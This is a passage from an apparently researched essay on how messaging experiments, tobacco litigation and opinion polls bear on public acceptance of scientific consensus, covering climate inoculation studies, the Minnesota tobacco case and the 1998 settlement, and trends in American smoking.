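The 27-country results suggest how both sides could find evidence for their view. The message moved beliefs about human causation about a fifth as far as estimates of agreement (0.10 against 0.47). If support for action then moved a fifth as far as belief, the effect would be 0.02, which is what Većkalov and colleagues measured. Reliably detecting an effect that small would take nearly 40,000 people in each group, and the study had about 3,500. So the indirect effect could exist, as van der Linden argues, but be too small to matter much to a legislature.

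Većkalov and colleagues found that right-leaning participants corrected their estimates of the consensus slightly more than others, probably because they started further from the truth. This counts against the idea that conservatives refuse to take in the consensus figure. It is weaker evidence against Kahan, because someone can learn what scientists think without agreeing with them. Only 362 of the participants were American, too few to say much about the United States, where the dispute over identity began. But the two meta-analyses they cite on this point found no difference by ideology, so a backfire seems to be the exception.

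Messages for and against a consensus can also cancel each other out. Cook and colleagues describe another experiment by van der Linden's group in which this happened after people read about the consensus and then about a petition whose sponsors claimed that 31,000 science graduates rejected it. Such messages can compete outside the laboratory too. *Selective and deceptive citation in the construction of dueling consensuses* (Beers, Nguyễn and colleagues, 2023) examined the sources that Twitter users shared while arguing about masks during the Covid-19 pandemic. Writers for and against masks cited many of the same papers as the scientists did, but selected and quoted them to suggest two opposite consensuses.

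### Warning people in advance

When doubt comes from a deceptive tactic, explaining the tactic beforehand may help. Psychologists call this inoculation, by analogy with a vaccine. People first receive a warning that someone may mislead them, along with a weakened example of the tactic or an explanation of how to answer it.

Cook and colleagues used examples from the cigarette companies. In the false-balance experiment, one group read how the companies had staged a debate to make scientists seem divided, and then read the misleading article. This group estimated agreement among climate scientists at 70.0%, about the same as people who had not read the misleading article.

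Their second experiment, with 392 Americans, used the petition of science graduates. The warning didn't mention the petition. It showed an old advertisement in which 20,679 physicians called Lucky Strike cigarettes "less irritating", and explained the use of "fake experts", people who seem qualified but have no relevant expertise. The petition pushed strong supporters of free markets further towards rejecting climate science, but only when they had not seen the warning. This is encouraging because a warning about one industry worked against a trick from another. But the result rests on fewer than 100 people per group and on a statistical interaction that a larger study might not reproduce.

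A larger study of a different kind had much less encouraging results. In *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*, Spampatti, Hahnel and colleagues (2023) showed most of their 6,816 participants 20 real tweets attacking climate science or policy. The tweets lowered people's belief that the climate is changing (an effect of 0.19), their belief that humans are responsible (0.12) and their positive feelings about climate action (0.33). Participants who read them also did less of a tedious number-checking task that paid for tree planting (0.24).

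Six groups first read a warning that politically motivated groups use misleading tactics. Each group's warning also included something different, such as the scientific consensus, the reasons to trust climate scientists or the moral case for action. None of the six warnings clearly protected people's beliefs, feelings or behaviour. Only one helped on any of the planned tests. It included an instruction to consider whether each claim was accurate, and it made people somewhat better at telling true headlines from false ones.

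Spampatti and colleagues could rule out benefits from the warnings above 0.20. The damage to feelings was 0.33, so the warnings left a good part of it in place. The damage to beliefs was smaller than 0.20, so this limit doesn't rule out that the warnings prevented all of it, although the estimated benefits were close to zero.

I don't think Spampatti's study refutes Cook and colleagues, who explained one trick in detail and then tested people on that trick. Most of Spampatti's warnings gave people a general reason to trust climate science or support action, and participants were then tested on 20 assorted claims. That test is closer to what people meet online, though. In an unplanned analysis, most of Spampatti's warnings did protect people's feelings against the first tweet, so the protection may have been real but worn off within minutes.

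*Psychological inoculation against climate doom* (O'Boyle, Shores and van der Linden, 2026) tested the method on exaggeration, teaching people to recognise extreme portrayals of climate change on a simulated social media site. Among 521 participants, the training made doom-laden posts seem more manipulative, an effect of 0.68, regardless of political leaning. Recognising manipulation is easier to teach than resisting it, so this large effect does not conflict with the small ones Spampatti and colleagues found. They also cite studies in which warnings made people more inclined to call *any* statement false, though they found no such effect themselves.

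### Saying who paid

Disclosing a study's sponsor also warns readers, but experiments have found different effects on credibility. Lacasse and Leo (2011), in *Knowledge of ghostwriting and financial conflicts-of-interest reduces the perceived credibility*, gave hospital clinicians one of two descriptions of an invented antidepressant trial. Clinicians' credibility scores were 31% lower when the lead investigator had several conflicts of interest than when there were none. Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, found that disclosing industry funding did not change how credible 393 Dutch psychiatrists thought a trial was. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, a 2014 trial, also found no large difference between family doctors who read research summaries with such disclosures and those who read them without.

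The strength of the disclosure probably explains some of this. Lacasse and Leo described an investigator with several conflicts of interest, which is far more alarming than a line naming the sponsor.

In a 2012 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues tested whether readers also discount good research when industry funds it. They wrote summaries of invented drug trials of high, medium or low quality, and varied the stated source of funding. The 269 American physicians who replied could tell the good trials from the bad ones, but they were less willing to prescribe a drug if the summary said a company had funded the trial. This reduced their willingness by about as much for the most rigorous trials as for the weakest.

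It is reasonable to trust even a company's rigorous trial somewhat less, unless the company registered all its trials in advance and published them. The physicians had no information about this, so they discounted every company's trials equally.

Companies can exploit this reaction as well as suffer from it. *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims* (2018) reported experiments in which alleging that a scientist had a conflict of interest changed people's attitudes to the scientist's claim, whereas calling the scientist sloppy or poorly educated did not. An industry that wants to discredit independent research therefore does better to attack the researchers' funding than their competence. For example, ExxonMobil's defenders could point to the Rockefeller funding of Supran and Oreskes's study without finding a mistake in it.

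### Short experiments and long controversies

Nearly all these studies measured people's answers within minutes. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, a 2023 meta-analysis, covers 42 studies of advance warnings, 35 of which measured the effects immediately. The participants also paid unusually close attention. Cook and colleagues' survey company excluded 341 of the first 1,092 people for failing attention checks, and Spampatti's participants had to wait up to 20 seconds before leaving each screen of a warning.

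The effects of a decades-long company campaign could build up. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* (2024) reports that people found sceptical claims more credible if they had already seen them even once, although about nine in ten of them accepted that humans are changing the climate. The effects could equally fade as people forget each message or hear the other side. Single-session experiments can't show which happens.

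The same uncertainty applies to the remedies. In a country evenly split over whether humans are changing the climate, a shift of 0.10 would raise acceptance to about 54%, but only if the message reached everyone and the change lasted. That would be worthwhile, but still well short of the large, stable majority that public closure requires.

An experiment also needs a group that did not get the message. Everyone in the United States lived through the cigarette companies' campaign, along with the Surgeon General's reports, the warning labels and the deaths of relatives who smoked, and no experiment can separate these influences after the fact. Experiments therefore can't date the campaign's effect any better than the companies' memos can, or show whether the controversy ended because people heard that scientists agreed.

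## Tobacco in court

Court records at least show when the cigarette companies stopped arguing and what they faced at the time. For forty years after 1954, smokers sued the companies and collected nothing. By the end of 1998 the companies had promised the states more than $200 billion and agreed to publish their files.

### Why smokers kept losing

Lawyers usually divide the suits into three waves. *The Conspiracy Theory and Tobacco Litigation* (Solberg 1997) dates the first to 1954–1973 and the second to 1983–1992. In both, individual smokers or their families sued over their own illnesses. First-wave plaintiffs had to prove that smoking had caused the cancer and that the manufacturer could have foreseen it. In *Lartigue*, tried in 1960, the jury sided with R. J. Reynolds and another company, and the judge was sure that the jurors had seen no proof that smoking caused the smoker's cancer.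 The appeals court agreed in 1963 that a manufacturer is not an insurer "against the unknowable".

The jury never saw Claude Teague's review of the cancer research, which had been in Reynolds's files for seven years. Ciresi, Walburn and Sutton (1999) are certain in *Decades of Deceit* that such documents would have changed the verdict. They represented Minnesota in its later case against the industry, so they are not neutral, but they quote company documents and court orders at length.

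By the 1980s every pack carried a health warning, and the companies now argued in court that everybody knew smoking was dangerous, so smokers had freely chosen the risk. Solberg reports that jurors tended to hold smokers responsible. Public acceptance of the science therefore helped the companies in court, even while they kept telling the public that the harm was unproven. Addiction was the weak point in this defence. "We can't defend continued smoking as free choice if the person was 'addicted'," an employee of the Tobacco Institute wrote in 1980, passing on a warning from the industry's lawyers.

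The companies also made suing them ruinously expensive. A lawyer for Reynolds wrote in 1988 that the company had won by making the other side spend all of its money. Company lawyers questioned minor witnesses all over the country and demanded records covering a plaintiff's whole life. They fought every request for company documents, and when they had to hand some over, they obtained confidentiality orders that stopped one smoker's lawyers from sharing them with another's.

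The case of Rose Cipollone, a New Jersey smoker who died of lung cancer, came closest to a breakthrough. Her lawyers obtained thousands of pages of internal documents, and in 1988 a jury awarded her husband $400,000, but an appeals court overturned the verdict. In a related case, Judge H. Lee Sarokin wrote that the industry might be "the king of concealment and disinformation" and ordered more files opened. The appeals court threw out the order and removed him from the case. In 1993, after ten years, the plaintiffs' law firm asked to withdraw because it could no longer afford to continue.

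Some of the Cipollone documents concerned the American Medical Association. Solberg recounts that in 1964 the association took $10 million from six cigarette companies for research on smoking instead of endorsing the Surgeon General's report, and later accepted another $8 million. At least 247 of the project's 795 grants went to institutions where members of the grants committee worked. For 14 years the companies could point to the project as evidence that the question was still open. By 1971 the association's executive vice president saw the project as a liability, but did not want to offend congressmen from tobacco states. A juror in 1970 who looked to the country's leading medical body for a neutral opinion would therefore have found it still running a research programme with the defendants' money.

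### A leak and a different kind of plaintiff

In April 1994 seven tobacco executives testified to a House subcommittee that they believed nicotine was not addictive. Cummings, Brown and Steger report in *Documents* that less than a month later a box of confidential Brown & Williamson papers reached Stanton Glantz, a professor of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, who studied the industry. Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a law firm working for the company, had copied the papers, which ran to about 4,000 pages. Brown & Williamson went to court to get them back and failed, and the university library put them on the internet.

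In July 1995 the *Journal of the American Medical Association* gave nearly half an issue to five papers on the documents. In one of them, *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995), Bero and colleagues concluded that scientific merit had played little role in the industry's choice of outside research projects. The leaked documents contradicted the executives' testimony almost at once and gave lawyers a better idea of what to ask for. But they covered only one company and its British affiliates, and Minnesota Public Radio's *STANTON GLANTZ...anti-tobacco researcher from University of California-San Francisco* (1998) compares them to a view through a keyhole.

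Mississippi and Minnesota also sued in 1994, seeking to recover the public money they had spent treating sick smokers. The companies could not easily blame a state for choosing to smoke, and a state was much harder to outspend than an individual plaintiff. Dozens of other states followed. Smokers' own suits also began to do better, and in 1996 a jury ordered Brown & Williamson to pay $750,000 in a lung cancer case.

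### How Minnesota opened the files

Many observers thought that the leak and the New Jersey cases had already brought out the important documents. The legal scholar Robert Rabin had written in 1992 that new lawsuits were unlikely to unearth egregious evidence of a cover-up. The companies offered Minnesota only what they had already produced elsewhere. Its lawyers refused and demanded everything on smoking and health through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents. Brown & Williamson objected that the phrase "smoking and health" was vague and ambiguous. The company had produced 1,350 pages across all its cases before 1994, and it went on to produce more than four million in Minnesota.

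Early in the litigation, the companies fought to withhold their document indexes. Their lawyers had compiled these in the 1980s, at a cost to Reynolds of $90 million, and argued that the indexes were confidential legal work. Judge Kenneth Fitzpatrick let them withhold anything that revealed a lawyer's opinion but ordered them to hand over basic facts such as titles, dates and authors. Without those facts, he calculated, five lawyers reading a page a minute for twelve hours a day would need nine years to get through the nine million pages then expected. The companies appealed as far as the US Supreme Court and lost.

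The harder fight was over attorney-client privilege, the rule that keeps communications between lawyers and their clients confidential. The companies claimed this or similar protection for more than 230,000 documents. Minnesota's lawyers replied that sending a scientific report to a lawyer does not make it legal advice. Reynolds had claimed privilege for more than 2,500 reports by one scientist, Frank Colby. When asked under oath whether the work had been for the whole company, Colby answered that it was "channeled through the lawyers".

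They also invoked the crime-fraud exception, under which privilege does not cover advice that helps a client commit a future crime or fraud. In May 1997 Fitzpatrick found that Minnesota had made an initial case that the exception applied. The companies had assured the public that they would not knowingly sell a dangerous product, while using lawyers to keep safety research secret. Fitzpatrick gave them a chance to rebut the finding before a court-appointed examiner, Mark Gehan.

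Fitzpatrick estimated that one person spending five minutes on each document would need more than six years to check every privilege claim. The judge therefore grouped the documents by subject, and Gehan read random samples. Once the companies knew which documents Gehan had picked, they dropped their privilege claims over many of them. That would have left only the documents with the strongest claims in the sample, so Gehan insisted on considering the others too. In February 1998, several weeks into the trial, Gehan recommended releasing about 39,000 documents, mostly on scientific research and the companies' public statements about health. In April, the Supreme Court refused to stop the release. A week later, *STATE'S CASE...more secret docs presented in court* (McCallum, 1998) described the state's lead lawyer introducing one company memo after another.

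Some lawyers dislike the precedent. McDermott, writing for the Sedona Conference, a legal research institute, sees a sustained attack on protections that lawyers need to prepare a case. The companies argued that they were entitled to a separate decision on every document. They had a point, since a sample cannot prove that every document in a category should be released. But privilege survived, since Gehan's recommendation left about five in six of the disputed documents confidential.

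The case settled on 8 May 1998, just before the jury was due to start deliberating. The companies agreed to pay Minnesota about $6.1 billion over 25 years, and to pay $469 million to the health insurer Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Minnesota, which had sued alongside the state. The settlement also kept the roughly 35 million pages the companies had handed over open to the public, at depositories in Minneapolis and in Guildford, England. Earlier plaintiffs had won documents that they then had to keep secret, but anyone could read these without suing.

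### The 1998 settlement

That November the four largest cigarette companies signed the Master Settlement Agreement with 46 states, the District of Columbia and five territories. The other four states, including Minnesota, had already settled separately. The companies agreed to pay $206 billion over 25 years and to post about 33 million pages of documents online. They gave up billboards and cartoon characters, and accepted limits on paying film-makers to show their brands (Morgenstern, Stoolmiller and colleagues, 2016, *Did limits on payments for tobacco placements in US movies...*). They also had to dissolve the Council for Tobacco Research, the Tobacco Institute and the Center for Indoor Air Research, which had funded work on second-hand smoke.

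The limits left many kinds of marketing untouched. *Reported awareness of tobacco advertising and promotion in China*, which compares several countries, reports that American spending on tobacco marketing rose by 22.3% in 1999, to $8.24 billion, which happens to equal the settlement's average annual cost to the companies. Spending on newspaper advertisements rose by 73%.

*Master Settlement Agreement (MSA) Spending and Tobacco Control Efforts* calls the agreement a "much watered-down" version of an earlier deal that the Senate had defeated. Other critics say that it worked mainly as a tax on smokers, so the people the companies had deceived paid most of the cost. The yearly payments rise and fall with the number of cigarettes sold, as a tax would, and the companies raised their wholesale prices by 45 cents a pack that same month.

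The critics also argue that the settlement protected the companies. Instead of facing state lawsuits that might have bankrupted them, they paid predictable instalments. Small manufacturers that did not join had to set money aside against future claims, so they could not easily undercut the big brands. The states gained a financial interest in the companies' survival, because the payments would end if people stopped smoking.

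This fairly describes where the money came from, but it is a weaker objection on health grounds, because people smoke less when cigarettes cost more. The states' use of the money is harder to defend. The settlement paid for one national campaign against youth smoking, called truth, but *Cost-Effectiveness of Using Mass Media to Prevent Tobacco Use among Youth* reports that the states "continue to severely underfund" programmes to prevent smoking and help people quit.

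### The first admissions

The Master Settlement Agreement did not require anyone to admit that smoking causes cancer, though Liggett had already done so. Liggett settled with five states in 1996, and in 1997 it acknowledged that smoking causes disease and is addictive, and gave up its claims to privilege.

The others moved more slowly. In October 1997 Philip Morris told a Senate committee that cigarettes were addictive "under some definitions", but insisted that a proper definition must include intoxication and physical withdrawal. According to *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction*, the company also promised to stop debating the issue, except in litigation. The following March its chief executive, Geoffrey Bible, testified in Minnesota that everybody in the world believed smoking causes disease. Asked how many people had died from smoking, he replied, "I don't know if anybody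 has died." In October 1999 Philip Morris acknowledged on its website an overwhelming medical consensus that smoking causes lung cancer, and a year later it said it agreed.

A company's website could still mislead readers about what the company accepted. *Tobacco industry statements in the US Department of Justice lawsuit* (Waxman, 2002), a report by Democratic staff in Congress, compared the companies' websites with their court filings. Philip Morris said on its site that public health officials considered second-hand smoke a cause of disease, but did not mention that it was disputing their conclusion in court.

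### The racketeering judgment

The court was hearing *United States v. Philip Morris*, which the Justice Department had brought in 1999 under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act, a law against organised crime. This was a deception suit, a claim that a company misled the public about the harm its product does. The government had to show that the companies had conspired to defraud the public, but not that smoking had made any particular person ill.

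The government first demanded $280 billion in past profits. An appeals court ruled in 2005 that the Act allowed only remedies that prevent future wrongdoing. California Healthline's *Federal Judge Rules Against Tobacco Companies* reports that the government then asked for $130 billion to help smokers quit, and later cut this to $14.5 billion. Judge Gladys Kessler awarded none of it.

Kessler's opinion of August 2006, about 1,700 pages long, was nevertheless a thorough defeat for the companies. *25-Year History of the Racketeering Lawsuit Against the Tobacco Industry* (American Cancer Society Cancer Action Network, 2024) quotes its central finding, that over more than fifty years the companies "lied, misrepresented, and deceived the American public". The deception covered the diseases smoking causes, the addictiveness of nicotine, low-tar cigarettes, the companies' control of nicotine levels,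 and second-hand smoke. Kessler also found that they had suppressed research and destroyed documents. She barred the companies from calling a cigarette "light" or "low tar" and from recreating the research bodies they had closed. The appeals court upheld most of the judgment, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2010.

Kessler also ordered the companies to publish corrective statements on all five subjects. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia set a February 2007 deadline for the first statements on cigarette packs, but the companies fought over the statements for more than a decade. *Association of Exposure to Court-Ordered Tobacco Industry Antismoking Advertisements* gives the dates below, except those for shops, which come from the Cancer Action Network.

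| Where the statements appeared | When |
|---|---|
| Newspapers | November 2017 to May 2018 |
| Television | November 2017 to November 2018 |
| Company websites | From June 2018 |
| Cigarette packs | From November 2018 |
| Shops | October 2023 to June 2025 |

The statements are blunt, such as "Smoking kills, on average, 1200 Americans. Every day." But the packs carried them nearly twelve years late, and *Prevalence and Characteristics of Twitter Posts About Court-Ordered, Tobacco-Related Corrective Statements* notes that Americans' media habits had changed considerably since Kessler chose newspapers and network television. When auditors first checked the shops, 16.4% were not complying, just over the 15% allowed. The companies owed a penalty of $3.5 million, which is what the industry spent on marketing every four hours in 1999.

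A case could also harm scientists who were not parties to it. The epidemiologist James Enstrom published a study, partly funded by the tobacco industry, that found little harm from second-hand smoke. In *Defending legitimate epidemiologic research*, Enstrom complains that the government's filings listed the study as an example of "scientific fraud". A racketeering trial can establish what a company knew and what it told people, but other epidemiologists are better placed to judge whether a study's methods are sound.

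### Keeping the companies out

The documents also changed how governments and scientists dealt with the industry. Gilmore and colleagues credit the documents with helping to start negotiations in 1996 on the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control. Article 5.3 of the treaty requires governments to protect their health policies from the industry. Under the article's guidelines, governments are to meet tobacco companies only when necessary and in the open, reject partnerships and voluntary agreements with them, and treat state-owned cigarette makers the same way.

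Britain, which once let the industry help write its "health hints", now applies the article more fully than most countries. Companies can still get round it by working through front groups or by approaching ministries other than health, whose officials may know little about the article. The United States has not ratified the treaty.

Scientific institutions set up their own barriers to tobacco-funded research. *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?* (Matthes, Fabbri et al., 2023) lists journals that no longer consider research paid for by tobacco companies, including *Tobacco Control* and the PLoS journals. Cancer Research UK and the Wellcome Trust have rules to keep the work they fund free of tobacco interests, and several universities refuse the industry's money. Most journals still rely on peer review and on authors to declare who paid them. A ban excludes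 sound industry studies along with misleading ones, but it guards against selective publication, which reviewers cannot detect.

The industry kept trying to regain influence. In 1999 the FDA asked the Institute of Medicine, a respected advisory body, how to assess cigarettes and other tobacco products that might be less harmful. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the ... Institute of Medicine Report* (Tan, Kyriss and Glantz, 2013) uses documents released through litigation to trace the companies' response. Philip Morris hired a lobbying firm to gain access to the process and offered the committee its scientists' expertise. Lawyers vetted the material the industry supplied. The companies were pleased with the final report, although Tan and colleagues accept that the committee might have reached the same conclusions without them.

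E-cigarettes and heated tobacco have since given the companies a new reason to do research. In 2017 Philip Morris International promised close to $1 billion to a new research body, the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World. Matthes and colleagues found that Philip Morris International and British American Tobacco (BAT) attended 213 outside scientific events between 2012 and 2021, presenting 356 posters and 77 talks. More than a quarter of the events were on toxicology, and US government agencies organised eight of them.

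Attending these events is not in itself deceptive, and somebody has to test the products. The companies sponsored only nine of the 88 events whose sponsors Matthes and colleagues could identify. It is more worrying that so much of the evidence on the new products comes from the companies that sell them, because regulators then have few independent results to compare it with.

### What exposure ended

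The timing suggests that exposing the companies mattered a great deal. They had denied for forty years that smoking causes cancer, and the largest of them conceded that it does within about six years of the leak. No new discovery about lung cancer in the 1990s explains the change. In *Hurt Q&A...Mayo doctor calls tobacco trial landmark* (Wolfe, 1998), Richard Hurt, the state's first witness in Minnesota, said the trial was as important as any warning from the Surgeon General.

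But scientists had settled the question about thirty years before the leak, from published studies and without seeing the companies' files. Jurors in the 1980s already accepted that smoking was dangerous, which is why the "personal choice" defence worked on them. Exposing the files therefore cannot have ended the scientific controversy, and it came too late to explain most of the change in public belief. It could still make people angrier with the companies, and it gave governments grounds to act against them.

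Litigation had also helped to prolong the denials, because the threat of lawsuits gave the companies a reason to deny the science for as long as they expected to win. In 1976 a senior BAT scientist, S. J. Green, wrote that the companies rejected any causal role for smoking in general because they hoped to avoid liability in particular cases. Four years later, a paper circulated at the top of BAT recommended admitting that smoking can cause lung cancer. Ciresi and colleagues report that BAT apparently decided against this because of "the severe constraint of the American legal position".

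This makes it hard to tell how much of the concession came from embarrassment and how much from money. Bible still professed ignorance in March 1998, after years of damaging revelations. Philip Morris accepted the science on lung cancer only after it had settled with every state, and Liggett conceded as part of a settlement. Both cases are consistent with the companies giving way once denial no longer protected them from large claims. The documents helped end that protection by making a trial much riskier.

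Policy changed more slowly. President Clinton said in 1996 that the leaked documents had influenced the decision to have the FDA regulate nicotine. The companies sued, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that the agency had no such power. Congress granted that power in 2009, but *Compromise or Capitulation?* lists the limits Congress set on it. Cigarettes already on sale by February 2007 did not need the agency's approval, menthol was exempt from the ban on flavours, and the FDA could not order companies to remove nicotine entirely.

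## Polls and consumption figures

By the time Congress gave the FDA power over cigarettes in 2009, most Americans had believed for more than forty years that smoking causes lung cancer. Pollsters had asked about it since January 1954, the month of the "Frank Statement", and government estimates of cigarette consumption go back to 1900. Comparing the polls with the consumption figures shows roughly when people's beliefs and smoking habits changed, but it is harder to explain why they changed.

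### When Americans accepted the link with cancer

Gallup asked people whether they believed smoking cigarettes was "one of the causes" of lung cancer. *North American Public Opinion on Health and Smoking* (Duch, Tedin and Williams, 2018) collects the answers up to the last reading in September 1999. The consumption figures come from *Consumption Data*, a table published by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

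| Year | Answered yes | Cigarettes per adult that year |
|---|---|---|
| 1954 | 39% | 3,546 |
| 1957 | 50% | 3,755 |
| 1960 | 50% | 4,171 |
| 1963 | 53% | 4,345 |
| 1964 | 62% | 4,194 |
| 1969 | 67% | 3,993 |
| 1972 | 71% | 4,043 |
| 1977 | 81% | 4,043 |
| 1981 | 83% | 3,836 |
| 1987 | 87% | 3,197 |
| 1990 | 94% | 2,834 |
| 1999 | 92% | 2,101 |

Most people had heard that smoking might cause lung cancer years before most believed it. In June 1954, 90% had heard or read the claim, but only 39% thought it was true. Belief reached 50% in the summer of 1957 and then levelled off, with Gallup's readings moving between 44% and 55% over the next five years. In June 1962 the figure was 47%. Health authorities in Britain and the United States were accepting the link during those same years. The companies' campaign is an obvious possible explanation for the pause, but more than four in ten adults smoked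 at the time and had their own reasons to hope the scientists were wrong. In March 1964, two months after the Surgeon General's report, 62% believed that smoking causes lung cancer, up nine points from the previous July.

Gallup's yes-or-no question missed some of the remaining doubt. In January 1965 the pollster Louis Harris asked whether smoking was a major cause of lung cancer, a minor cause, or whether science could not yet tell. Duch and colleagues report that 40% called it a major cause and 39% said science could not yet tell, which was the cigarette companies' position. Four years later 27% still gave that answer. The public controversy over lung cancer seems to have closed in the 1970s, because belief that smoking causes the disease passed 70% in 1971 and 80% in 1977 and never fell back. Belief among Canadians rose similarly, from 38% in 1954 to 54% in 1963 and 89% in 1979, though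 the wording of the question changed.

The belief that smoking causes heart disease spread later than the belief that it causes lung cancer, and the science also developed later. In March 1964, half of Americans thought smoking was a cause of heart disease. In 1977, 68% did, compared with 81% for lung cancer.

People's habits changed more slowly than their beliefs. Between 1963 and 1977, the share who accepted the link between smoking and lung cancer rose by 28 points, while consumption per adult fell by only 7%. Over the next thirteen years, belief had little room left to rise, and consumption fell by 30%. *U.S. Smoking Habits Have Come a Long Way, Baby* (Blizzard, 2004) gives Gallup's figures on smoking rates, which show the same delay. Between 40% and 45% of adults reported smoking in every period from 1944 to 1972, before the share fell to 28% by 1989. *Poll Finds Cigarette Use Continues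 to be Low Among U.S. Adults* (Partnership to End Addiction) describes a recent poll that put the share at 12%.

Nicotine addiction accounts for much of the delay. According to CDC's history of the anti-smoking movement, smoking-related diseases also take decades to develop, so many smokers in 1964 had yet to watch a friend or relative die of one. At a congressional hearing in 1969, a congressman pointed out that all four government witnesses for stronger health warnings, including the Surgeon General, were smokers themselves.

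### Reports, broadcasts and the advertising ban

Because nobody randomly assigned Americans to hear about the Surgeon General's report, economists look for quasi-experiments, in which a measure takes effect suddenly or affects one group and not another. *Changes in the Smoking-and-Health Environment*, a chapter of the Surgeon General's 1989 report, reviews dozens of these studies.

In December 1952, before any government had acted, *Reader's Digest* reprinted an article called "Cancer by the Carton", and other magazines took up the subject. Consumption per adult fell by 2.8% in 1953 and 6.1% in 1954, but by 1958 it had passed its old level. Meanwhile, filter cigarettes rose from 1% of the market in 1952 to 38% in 1957. Many smokers had evidently responded to the news by switching to filters instead of quitting.

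The 1964 report had a similarly brief effect on total consumption. Consumption per adult fell by 3.5% that year and recovered more than half of that within two years. According to *Changes in the Smoking-and-Health Environment*, most studies find that major public events like this cut consumption by about 3% to 8% in the year they happened, and many conclude that the effect soon wore off.

The national total hides a large difference by education. Aizer and Stroud (2010), in *Education, Knowledge and the Evolution of Disparities in Health*, used records of pregnant women from 1959 to 1966 and found that more educated women cut their smoking immediately after the report, while less educated women did not. Blood tests for cotinine, which the body makes from nicotine, confirmed what the women said. This is better evidence that the report reduced smoking than the dip in the national figures, because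 a price rise or a change in the economy in 1964 would probably have affected the less educated women at least as much. Educated women who lived among other educated women cut down more, so people seem to have responded to their neighbours as well as to the news. The gap in smoking between the two groups grew until the 1980s and then closed.

From 1967, smokers heard the warnings on television. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that year that cigarette commercials presented one side of a controversial issue and so fell under the fairness doctrine, the balance rule for broadcasters. Stations had to run roughly one free anti-smoking message for every three cigarette commercials. The rule helped the side with the stronger evidence because cigarette commercials had previously run unopposed, whereas balance usually helps the side with the weaker evidence.

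Consumption per adult fell in each of the four years the messages were broadcast, by a total of about 7%. Most economists credit the messages with at least some of this decline, and the highest estimates of their effect are 14% of consumption. One study found no separate effect. Another estimated that the messages cut teenage smoking by 5.2% in the first year and by less in the second, once the novelty had worn off. Real cigarette prices also rose throughout this period, which makes the effect of the messages harder to measure.

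In 1971 a federal law took cigarette commercials off television and radio, and stations no longer had to air anti-smoking messages in reply. By 1973 consumption per adult was 4% higher than in 1970, even though real prices kept rising in 1971 and 1972. The economist James Hamilton estimated in 1972 that cigarette advertising raised consumption by 95 cigarettes per adult a year and that the anti-smoking messages lowered it by 531. By his estimates, the companies gained from losing both. They had agreed to the ban, and according to CDC's history their agreement "may not have been unwilling". But economists disagree about the ban more than about any of the other measures. Several found that broadcast bans reduced smoking slightly, and studies of Britain's ban, which dates from 1965, often found an effect that faded within two to five years. None of these studies could measure the effect of a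 whole generation growing up without the commercials.

Some stations kept showing anti-smoking messages voluntarily, and the cigarette companies demanded airtime to answer them. The FCC refused, after an inquiry largely about whether the effect of smoking on health was still controversial. According to Justia's text of the case, the companies complained that the FCC itself had treated the subject as controversial in 1967. The appeals court upheld the refusal in *Larus & Brother Co., Inc. v. Fed. Commc'ns Comm'n* (Butzner, 1971), so the rule that had put the science on the air did not have to give the companies a permanent right of reply.

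### Prices and indoor smoking laws

Consumption tends to fall when cigarettes cost more. The federal government doubled its cigarette tax at the start of 1983, and consumption per adult dropped by 6.7% that year, the steepest fall since 1932. It dropped by 7.6% in 1999, after the companies added 45 cents to the price of a pack in late November 1998. But it had also dropped by 6.1% in 1998, when that increase was in effect only for the last weeks of the year. Earlier price increases and publicity from the lawsuits may each explain part of the 1998 fall. The yearly totals behind these percentages are rounded, mostly to the nearest five billion cigarettes, which can move a single year's change by about a percentage point.

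California shows how easily two measures can be confused. The state raised its cigarette tax by 25 cents a pack in January 1989 and began an anti-smoking advertising campaign in April 1990. Officials credited the campaign when surveys found fewer smokers than the earlier trend predicted. In response, *Up in Smoke* (1991), from the libertarian magazine Reason, cited the state's own sales figures. Purchases had fallen by about 14% between 1988 and 1989, before the advertisements began, and by only about 1% in the first nine months of the campaign. That points to the tax as the cause, although some Californians may have been buying cigarettes in neighbouring states, and nine months is a short time to judge a campaign.

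Tax evidence is usually stronger than this because states have raised their taxes at different times, so economists can compare a state that has just raised its tax with states that have not. But DeCicca, Kenkel and Lovenheim (2022) find in *The Economics of Tobacco Regulation* that substantial debate remains about how well tobacco regulations work. Donald Kenkel reports a general perception that later tax rises reduced smoking less than the early estimates implied. State taxes roughly quadrupled in twenty years, which gave smokers a good reason to buy cigarettes across a border or online.

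The evidence on indoor smoking laws was weaker still when the Surgeon General's office reviewed it in 1989. Three studies found people smoked less where the laws were stricter, but none concluded that the laws were the reason. A state with few smokers can pass such a law more easily, so low consumption may have led to the laws. Kenneth Warner, an economist who studied smoking policy, thought a growing dislike of smoking had caused both the laws and the lower consumption.

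### Smoking without the campaign

In *Effects of the antismoking campaign*, Warner (1989) also tried to estimate the combined effect of anti-smoking events, by calculating how much Americans would have smoked if nobody had ever told them that it was dangerous. Warner fitted an equation to consumption from 1947 to 1987, using prices, the years of major anti-smoking events and the previous year's consumption, and then removed the estimated effect of the events. Since each year's smoking depends partly on the year before, an effect in 1964 carries over into later years.

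On this estimate, consumption in 1987 would have been 79% to 89% higher, or about 5,700 to 6,000 cigarettes per adult instead of 3,197. The higher figure assumes that legislators would not have raised taxes without the health evidence. The small difference between the two figures suggests that publicity had reduced consumption much more than price had up to that point.

A separate calculation, by generation, gave 91 million smokers in 1985 without the campaign, compared with an actual 56 million. The share of women who smoked barely changed between 1964 and the late 1970s, which many people took to mean that women had ignored the warnings. Warner and a colleague argued that women had started smoking later than men and were following the same upward path two or three decades behind. They estimated that 54% of women born in the 1950s would have smoked in 1985 without the campaign, compared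 with the 32% who did.

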